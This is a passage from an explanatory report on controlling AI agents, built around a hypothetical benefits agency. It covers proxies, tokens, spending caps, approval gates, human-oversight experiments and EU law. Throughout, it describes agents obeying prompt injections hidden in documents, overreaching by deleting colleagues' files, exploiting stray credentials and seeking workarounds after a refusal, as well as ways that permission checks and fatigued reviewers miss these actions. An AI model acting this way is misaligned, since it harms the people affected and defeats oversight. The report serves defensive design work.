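| Duration | Tokens that last 15 minutes, with renewal only during working hours |

Purpose is the hardest of these limits to enforce. Software can check that a payment belongs to an open application, but not that the household needs the money for heating. In practice, the agency has to replace each purpose with facts a computer can look up, and anything that matches them will pass.

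It is also hard to know in advance what access a task needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent can often reach the same goal in several ways that need different permissions. To read a payslip in a foreign language, the heating agent might use software on the agency's own servers or send the payslip to an online translation service. Both routes produce an income figure, but the online service also receives the applicant's salary and address.

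Some researchers have agents propose a plan and then give them only the permissions it needs. This keeps access narrow unless the plan is too broad. For routine work like grant applications, a fixed list of permissions is probably better. If the agent can't read a document under its existing permissions, it can pass the file to a clerk.

### Checking every call outside the model

Someone or something has to apply these limits each time the agent acts. Surapani and colleagues argue for doing this at the tool call, when the agent asks another program to read, change or send something. A check at login isn't enough, because the agent may do something quite different an hour later.

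A common arrangement puts a separate program, called a proxy, between the agent and its tools. The steps for a payment are roughly these:

1. The model writes a request to pay 230 euros on file 4471.
2. The proxy checks the token's signature, expiry time and permitted operation.
3. It looks up file 4471 and compares the amount and the account with the agency's own records.
4. It checks how much the agent has already paid this hour and today.
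5. It forwards the request, blocks it or holds it for a person.
6. It records the request and the outcome.

None of these steps depends on the model's agreement, or even on whether the model has the rule in its instructions.

Yan built a proxy of this kind for ordinary users, who set rules such as requiring an agent to ask before spending money. A language model labels each tool by the kinds of action it performs, such as spending or deleting, and the proxy applies the user's rule for those actions. If several rules apply, the proxy uses the strictest, and if the labeling fails, it asks the user. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model's full set of labels matched the human labels 69% of the time, and its main label was acceptable 90% of the time. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on everyday tools may be higher.

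Such errors matter because the model relies on the tool's name and description, and an untrustworthy supplier could make these misleading. The heating agency doesn't have this problem if it uses only a dozen tools, because its staff can read the documentation, test each tool and write the rules by hand.

The proxy can't enforce limits if the agent can go around it. NIST warns that agents may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials that give them more access than anyone intended. The agency should keep the payment credentials in the proxy, where the agent can't read them, and set the payments system to reject requests from anywhere else. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that separate credentials from the agent this way. One ties a user's approval to an exact description of the operation, and the program that holds the credentials carries out only that operation.

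Even a perfect proxy is better at checking an agent's actions than the content of its messages. Air Canada's chatbot had permission to answer customers' questions, but it answered wrongly. Similarly, a proxy can confirm that the heating agent is writing to the right applicant, but it will usually miss a false statement about her right to reapply.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also stay within its own permissions while doing something for a user that the user isn't allowed to do. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a name from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected folder because it stored usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote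 the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

Language-model agents are especially prone to this because they read instructions and evidence as the same kind of text. If the agent obeys a prompt injection in an applicant's PDF, the payments system still receives a valid token from the right agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a way of borrowing authority. The applicant has no power to order a payment, but she uses the official's power through the agent.

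The proposed remedy is to check where a request came from as well as who sent it. Some proxies already trace the source of sensitive values. At the heating agency, the proxy could accept bank account numbers only from the agency's own register. If a document the agent read contained an injected instruction to pay a different account, the payment would then fail even if the model followed the instruction.

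Zhou and Zhang make a related distinction between information that may influence a decision and information that may authorise an action. A payslip may influence the agent's calculation of income, but nothing written on it may authorise a payment. This distinction doesn't help against an ordinary forgery. A false salary on a convincing payslip comes from the source the agency expects, so the agency still needs to check the salary against the tax register.

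### Passing work to another agent

Large tasks often involve several agents. The main heating agent might ask another agent to read the documents on file 4471, and that agent might use a third to translate one of them. If each agent passes on its own token, the translator can make payments.

Authority should instead narrow at every step, which engineers call attenuation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets, and suggests conditions as strict as a ten-second expiry. The main agent could give the reading agent access to file 4471 for two minutes, with no right to pay anyone.

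Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, enforce this narrowing with a chain of codes. The method uses a function called HMAC, which combines a secret and a piece of text into a code that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. The issuing service starts with a secret key *k*:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token number)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read file 4471 only")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "expires at 10:02")

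The main agent keeps *s*₀ and passes on the restrictions with *s*₂. The reading agent can add another restriction by computing *s*₃. It can't remove the expiry time, because it would need *s*₁, which it can't recover from *s*₂. The service has *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check that the final code matches.

The mathematics prevents an agent from widening the authority it received, but not from passing on too much of it. If the main agent fails to restrict the token to one file, the signature will still be valid. Some systems have a model choose the restrictions by comparing the available permissions with the task, which saves work but again relies on fallible judgement.

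Standard delegation tokens handle chains of agents less well. An RFC 8693 token can list earlier agents, but only for information, and access depends on the person and the current agent. Ibrahim and Li also object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody had listed. They propose recording delegations in a central graph and checking it at every request. The agency could then change a permission immediately, but every system would depend on that graph being available and up to date.

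### Why a chain is hard to revoke

Revoking the main agent's token doesn't necessarily stop the agents below it. They may hold their own tokens, which other services accept without checking with the agency that they are still valid. Zhou and Zhang describe other things that can outlast a permission. An agent may keep working after the agent that assigned its task has changed its plan, a copy of some data may survive the loss of access to the original, and a message may already be waiting in a queue. If software receives no confirmation of a payment request, it may resend the request and pay twice.

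Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a faulty agent. If the payments system checks only the token's expiry time, a faulty heating agent could keep making payments for up to 15 minutes after the agency revoked its access. At one 400-euro payment a second, it could pay out 360,000 euros in that time without a cap. The payments system's hourly cap would limit that to 20,000 euros.

Cutting off every agent in the chain isn't always right either, because two departments may share an agent. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, removes only the revoked link and lets a shared agent keep its access if another valid chain still supports it. The heating department could then withdraw its permission from a document reader without stopping the housing department's work. In an emergency shutdown, though, the agency may well prefer to stop both departments' tasks and work out later which ones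 can resume.

### Signed payment mandates

Shops and banks face a similar problem when an agent spends someone else's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are records of what a user agreed to. Each mandate has a cryptographic signature that makes later changes detectable.

If the user is present, the merchant signs the exact basket and price, and the user signs to approve them. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an intent mandate with conditions such as the product type, a maximum price and an expiry date. A separate payment mandate can show the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present. In a dispute, the parties can compare the purchase with what she signed.

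The signature is good evidence that she agreed to the terms, but the terms may be poor. People may well write broader conditions than they need. For example, a mandate to buy two concert tickets for under 200 euros permits seats behind a pillar.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter design by ChainIT, the company they run, for business payments. The software turns the payer, recipient, account, amount and other details into a short code called a digest. It then issues a credential that works once, for a payment with that exact digest. If someone changes the account after approval, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails. The agent's ordinary session credential lets it gather information and propose a payment, but never make one. This is a vendor's description of its own design, so it illustrates such a control but isn't evidence of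 how well it works.

The heating agency could use the same idea without buying the product. Its proxy could issue a single-use approval to pay 230 euros into the account registered in file 4471. A compromised agent would then have nothing it could reuse for another household.

### When permitted actions add up to something forbidden

Each of an agent's actions can pass all of these checks and still contribute to a forbidden result. The heating agent can pay up to 400 euros without a clerk's approval, so it could split a 900-euro grant into three payments of 300. It might also need to read medical notes, because some applicants qualify for extra heating on health grounds, and to send emails asking for missing documents. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but an agent with both could email someone's diagnosis to a stranger.

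Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on such combinations as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents, along with enforcement while an agent runs. The basic remedy is for the proxy to keep a record of what the agent has already done. It could then add up all payments to a household before approving another, or block emails to anyone but the applicant once the agent has opened her medical notes.

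Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session along with its budget and permitted scope, and rejects forbidden combinations. Its guarantee depends on adequate written restrictions and on the system deciding on requests one at a time.

The order of decisions matters especially for money. Suppose 400 euros remain in the hourly budget and two requests for 400 euros arrive together. If the proxy checks both before it records either, both pass. ChainIT's design avoids this by reserving the amount before it issues the payment credential, so no budget remains for the later request. If the payment fails, the software can release the reservation.

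An agent can also get around a rule by accident if the software tracks only one session's history. The agent might read the medical notes in the morning and send the email in the afternoon, in a new session. Ten copies of the agent, each with its own daily budget, might together exceed the spending limit. The agency should therefore attach the spending limit to the grant budget and the privacy rule to the data, so that both apply across all agents and sessions.

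Someone still has to think of the combination before software can block it. The agency will probably think of split payments, because people have long used them to get around approval limits. An agent with many tools may well find a combination that nobody has tried.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn these techniques into practical guidance, but so far it has produced mostly groundwork. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to handle data that becomes sensitive only when an agent combines it. The paper covers agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted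 outside sources for later.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's August blog post described the problems with shared passwords, permanent keys and broad access. It also pointed to newer standards that can express more precise permissions or carry limits through a chain of agents. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

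The most finished result is NIST's (2026) set of guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, published in final form on 15 September. They recommend how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, 2026). The guidelines apply to tokens in general, so they are useful for agents but don't specify what an agent's token should permit.

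The demonstration was still being planned in November. NIST intends to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide with the details. Until then, an organisation has to assemble its own controls from existing standards and research prototypes, and should probably test the combination more carefully than any single part.

### What the heating agency's caps can and cannot do

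Spending caps are the simplest of these controls, and the heating agency can work out fairly precisely what they achieve. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay out 400 euros, its limit for a single payment, every second. Without a cap on the total, it would pay out 1.44 million euros in an hour (3,600 × 400), or 11.52 million in an eight-hour day.

With a cap of 20,000 euros an hour, the payments system stops the agent after 50 payments, which takes 50 seconds. If nobody responds, the agent can pay another 20,000 euros in each of the next six hours and 10,000 in the eighth, when it reaches the daily cap of 150,000 euros. The maximum daily loss is therefore about 1.3% of what it would be without the caps. If someone stops the agent within the first hour, the loss is at most 20,000 euros.

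Normal work fits comfortably within these limits, since the agent's usual 120,000 euros averages 15,000 an hour over eight hours. Because this average is below the hourly cap, the software should alert a person when the agent reaches the cap, not just wait for the next hour. The cap should also apply to any rolling 60-minute period. If the count reset at ten o'clock, the agent could make 50 payments just before ten and 50 just after, and pay out 40,000 euros in under two minutes.

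The caps will sometimes block correct payments. If a cold spell doubled the number of valid applications, the agency would owe 240,000 euros a day, and the daily cap would hold back 90,000 of that, or 450 average grants. The system's owner therefore needs a quick way to raise the cap for a few days. The agent must not have that power, since a fault or an injected instruction could then remove the limit.

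Slow fraud is harder to catch. On a normal day the agency leaves 30,000 euros of its daily cap unused, so a fraudster could collect 75 payments of 400 euros, spread over the day, without exceeding either cap. Checks on individual accounts and households would make such fraud more difficult, and sampling the agent's approvals might reveal it, but a lower cap would mostly delay honest applicants.

The spending caps don't detect wrongful refusals, because refusing someone spends no money. An agent that refused all 1,000 applicants would stay within every cap. An alarm for unusually few approvals would catch that failure, but not the 20 wrong refusals a day. Even if each application independently had a 60% chance of approval, the daily number of approvals would have a standard deviation of about 15 (√(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5). The 20 errors also happen every day, so they are already part of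 what the agency regards as normal.

The agency's table allows only a person to issue a refusal, and the case system can enforce that rule. The system could let the agent mark a file only as "refusal proposed" and accept a final refusal only from a reviewer's account. A hurried reviewer may still approve the agent's mistakes.

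## Asking a person to approve an agent's actions

An approval gate is a point at which an agent must wait for a yes or no before it acts. The heating agency has one for refusals and another for unusually large grants, which a clerk approves. Most software for building agents can already pause them, so it is harder to decide which actions should wait for approval, what the clerk should see, and whether she should approve single steps or a whole plan.

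*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to decide which actions need a person's approval. Software blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a harmless list, and sends the rest to a person. How an action is classified depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it, much as in the heating agency's table of tasks.

If the clerk approves a plan, such as "pay the 31 large grants on this list and ask 12 applicants for missing payslips", she sees the whole task before the agent starts. A plan is easier to judge than 43 separate requests. But the agent may come across something the plan didn't cover, such as an injected instruction in a payslip that nobody had read when she approved the plan.

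Commercial agents tend to give users little choice in how they approve actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 systems proposed by researchers. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated review that users could barely inspect or adjust. Michael and Roesner found no way for users to approve an action in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode.

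### What 1,053 testers approved

The most striking evidence on how people answer approval prompts comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and it edits files and runs commands on their computers.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

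The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the check.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have said yes many times stop reading what they approve. The decline may also partly reflect who got through 50 prompts, since those testers may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the commands, because the catch rate was already very low early in the session.

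Anthropic's usage data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, since nearly all of the commands are presumably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read them. That figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because nobody planted any to test them, and a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point.

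Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing rule that allows certain commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

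### What the automated check can judge

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the design. Actions that only read files go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse. A second language model reviews most of the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, since they could contain injected instructions. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass examines them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks a person.

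The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

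Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the permission check approves the deletion.

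Claude Code's check approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. These figures are a somewhat unfair measure of the checks, because 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human colleague might not have known the rule. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch, the checks approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents improved even more, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the sentence included.

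The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a busy person's instructions usually are. Still, the experiment shows that the 89% applies narrowly. Anthropic's check is good at recognising obviously dangerous commands. The actions in Yang and colleagues' experiment looked ordinary and were wrong only because they affected something outside the task, such as a colleague's files or the wrong part of the system. The heating agent's most likely errors are similar, since a payment to the wrong household looks the same as a payment to the right one.

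### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide beforehand what an agent may do. In August 2026 Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for or allowed.

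One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participants. A third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who decided case by case blocked about 60% of the overreach, while those who set their own rules blocked about 40%, an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points. The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually approved. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

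| Overreach action | Approved by people deciding case by case | Approved by rule-writers, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

The last column could be misleading, because people who chose "never" saw no prompt, so those who did answer prompts may have been more permissive. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreach went ahead in the rule-writing group, against 40% in the case-by-case group, even when automatic blocks and approvals are included. People who had written a rule may have felt that they had already been careful, but the experiment can't show whether this was the reason. Assignment to the groups also wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited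 some of the rule-writers later, though the gap was similar among the earlier participants.

Firm rules ("allow" or "never") worked better than "ask" rules. They decided 46 overreach actions and blocked 31 of them (67%), while people refused only 33% of the actions they were asked about. Most people still avoided firm rules. No task that day required the assistant to read private information, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with the work, but only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. They couldn't know in advance what the tasks would require, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious option.

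### Why the two experiments disagree

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Yan's case-by-case group blocked 60% of the overreach. The number of prompts explains some of the gap, since Yan's participants answered at most 18 and some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. But even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught a much smaller share than Yan's participants did.

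The type of action probably matters more. Anyone can judge a request to read private messages, but a dangerous command may look much like the harmless ones before it. People also tend to miss things that rarely occur, and Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command in a whole session, while 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. Professional testers may also be used to clicking through technical prompts, while Yan's participants were probably new to supervising an agent.

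An agent can also overreach without doing anything dangerous. Many travellers would be glad if an assistant called the airport to confirm their flight, so approving that call is hardly a failure of oversight. The case-by-case group blocked 68% of the other overreaching actions.

The experiments also differed in who made the final decision. Anthropic's check could block a command by itself, while Yan's could only pass an action to the participant. Participants with this check blocked 54% of the overreach, slightly less than those who decided everything themselves. That figure mostly measures people's decisions, because the model passed on all 7 overreach actions and people then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all 7, along with 3 of the 11 actions the user needed.

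Anthropic has a commercial interest in its result, because an agent that doesn't wait for people is a more attractive product. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It doesn't report a false-alarm rate from the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100%. The nearest figure is the 0.4% from its own staff's work. Anthropic employees told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, which suggests that they believe in it but doesn't show that they are right.

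The test setting probably made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer about to change her employer's live database would presumably read more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems. Yan's participants had nothing real at stake either, so neither 13.6% nor 60% is a good estimate for a clerk at the heating agency. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% for clearly dangerous commands is too wide for a moderate bias to reverse.

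Anthropic also reports data from real work, which are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

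### What the prompt shows

People may approve harmful actions because the prompt doesn't contain the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Inadequate or missing user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but reveals nothing about the code inside. People are more likely to report serious harm than uneventful use, so these counts don't measure how often review fails.

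Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, a problem that also affects the heating agent. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested better prompts on this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable.

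Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, of which half were unsafe:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
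| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point improvement, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers, because half the requests were unsafe.

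The heating agency could apply this easily. A prompt reading "Pay 300 euros on file 4471" is easy to approve. The clerk would probably hesitate if it also showed that this is the household's third payment this week and brings the total to 900 euros. But she might come to rely on the added sentence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of the violations, so the rest would have reached a reviewer without a warning.

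### Who answers for an automated approval

When a person approves an agent's action, the log records her name, and she can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an action she barely looked at. After 50 approval prompts, Anthropic's testers approved about 19 out of 20 dangerous commands, so an approval given after many prompts is poor evidence that anyone judged the action acceptable. If an automated check replaces her approval, she is no longer named as the person who made the decision, but someone else has to answer for it.

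Neither Air Canada's chatbot nor Workday's screening tools involved a check of this kind, so those cases don't settle who answers when the check approves something it shouldn't. The rule that each party answers for what only it can see or change is still a good start. The provider built the check, knows how often it fails and often decides whether it is on. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code. If a provider makes a check the default and advertises it as safer than people, the provider should answer when the check approves something plainly dangerous.

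If the heating agency bought a check designed for programmers' commands and used it to approve grants, that would be the agency's mistake, even if the check worked well on commands. The user is responsible for her request, but she shouldn't have to answer for an action she neither requested nor saw.

Responsibility is hard to assign when a system misreads a user's instruction as consent. If a user says "clean up the old files" and the agent deletes a colleague's work, the provider can point to the instruction in the log as apparent permission. But providers can foresee that people will often give vague instructions, so they should bear at least part of the responsibility when the check approves an action based on a guess instead of asking the user to clarify.

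Some misses also come from the provider's own choices. Codex's check rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. In an earlier run, the researchers couldn't explain 10 of its 17 misses because they hadn't saved the full reasoning. A deployer who wants to know why a check approved an action has to save the check's reasoning along with its decision.

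### How to spend fifty questions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer answers a prompt for every action and catches 5% of the harmful ones, the rate Anthropic measured after 50 prompts. On average, she stops one harmful action every two days.

Suppose that software ranks the actions by risk and asks her only about the top 50, which contain 7 of the 10 harmful ones. The other 3 go ahead without her approval. If she still caught only 5%, she would stop 0.35 a day, down from 0.5. To stop more than before, she would have to catch more than 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 7.1%, of the harmful actions she is asked about.

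| What the reviewer sees | Share of harmful actions caught | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 5% | 0.5 |
| The riskiest 50 | 5% | 0.35 |
| The riskiest 50 | 7.1% | 0.5 |
| The riskiest 50 | 17%, as early in Anthropic's sessions | 1.2 |
| The riskiest 50 | 60%, as in Yan's case-by-case group | 4.2 |

A reviewer asked about everything would also be fresher at the start of the day. If she caught 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, she would stop 0.56, and the shorter list would need a catch rate of 8% to do better. The shorter list also leaves her time to read. At 33 seconds a decision, 1,000 prompts take more than nine hours and 50 take 28 minutes.

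The result depends heavily on the ranking. If the top 50 contained only 3 of the harmful actions, she would need to catch almost 17% of those 3 to stop as many as she would if asked about every action. Even with the better ranking, catching 17% of the harmful actions she sees would stop only about one in ten overall, so neither arrangement is adequate by itself. The spending caps and permissions still have to limit what the missed actions can do.

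Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar pattern in a simulation. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a certain number of prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 prompts and 125 actions, the safest policy required approval for about 72% of the actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones. Requiring approval for every action let through 39%. Turan built the fatigue into the model, so the result isn't independent evidence that reviewers tire. It does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue, by making an agent send dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one.

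### Designing the gate

The evidence supports some fairly specific rules, though several rest on a single experiment:

- Save the questions for actions that would be costly and hard to undo. For the rest, let people review the results in a batch. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject it. The heating agency could likewise hold the day's payments until a clerk has looked through the unusual ones. A leaked diagnosis can't be recalled, so a gate for that has to come first.

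- State the limits of the task in the request or in a standing policy. "Write only to today's applicants, and only about missing documents" gives both the agent and the check something to go by.

- Where the answer should always be no, write "never". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the person is busier.

- Show the exact action, the original instruction and the combined effect with earlier steps, and let the reviewer open the records behind them.

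- If an automated check flags an action as dangerous, don't let the same hurried user wave it through with one click. Yan's participants approved nearly half of what the model had flagged and shouldn't have gone ahead. The check will sometimes block necessary work, so someone else should be able to release it after reading the file.

- Don't turn repeated approvals into a permanent permission automatically. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that a series of yeses may reflect fatigue and not a preference. They also recommend distinguishing a no to one action from a no to the whole approach. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to do what the user has just refused.

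- Measure the gate with seeded errors, at the end of a shift as well as the beginning. If reviewers catch 5%, the agency should ask fewer questions or give the agent less to do. Fewer questions carry a risk of their own, since people who rarely judge a case may lose the skill.

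## Human review of decisions about people

The heating agency's case system accepts a refusal only from a reviewer's account, so a person signs each of the 400 refusals a day. Legislators often rely on this kind of sign-off when software helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job. They have specified in some detail who the reviewer must be and what she must be able to do, but not how many errors she must catch.

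### What the AI Act requires of overseers and their employers

For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the rule on human oversight, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system has to enable overseers to:

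- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there are signs that it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

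Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty on automation bias is especially weak, since a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. An applicant's lawyer could argue that an agency withholds "necessary support" when it allows 3.6 minutes for work that takes 15. This reading seems reasonable, but no court can test it before the duties start to apply in December 2027.

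### When the machine's output is already the decision

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog (2023) splits this into three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, it is solely automated, and it has such effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A public agency would normally need such a law.

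An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having a person act on the machine's output. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a version of this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA could say it had only supplied a number, and the bank could say its own staff had decided.

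In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU's press release described scoring used this way as "prohibited in principle", and the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

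The ruling doesn't settle the heating agency's case, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while the agency both runs the agent and signs the refusals. But if reviewers sign almost every draft, the draft determines the outcome much as the score did. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 also require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

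In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to this shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first draft from the Council, which represents the national governments, appeared to drop this change.

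The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a later draft from June, keeps the right and makes a smaller change, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would help lenders but not the heating agency, which has no contract with its applicants.

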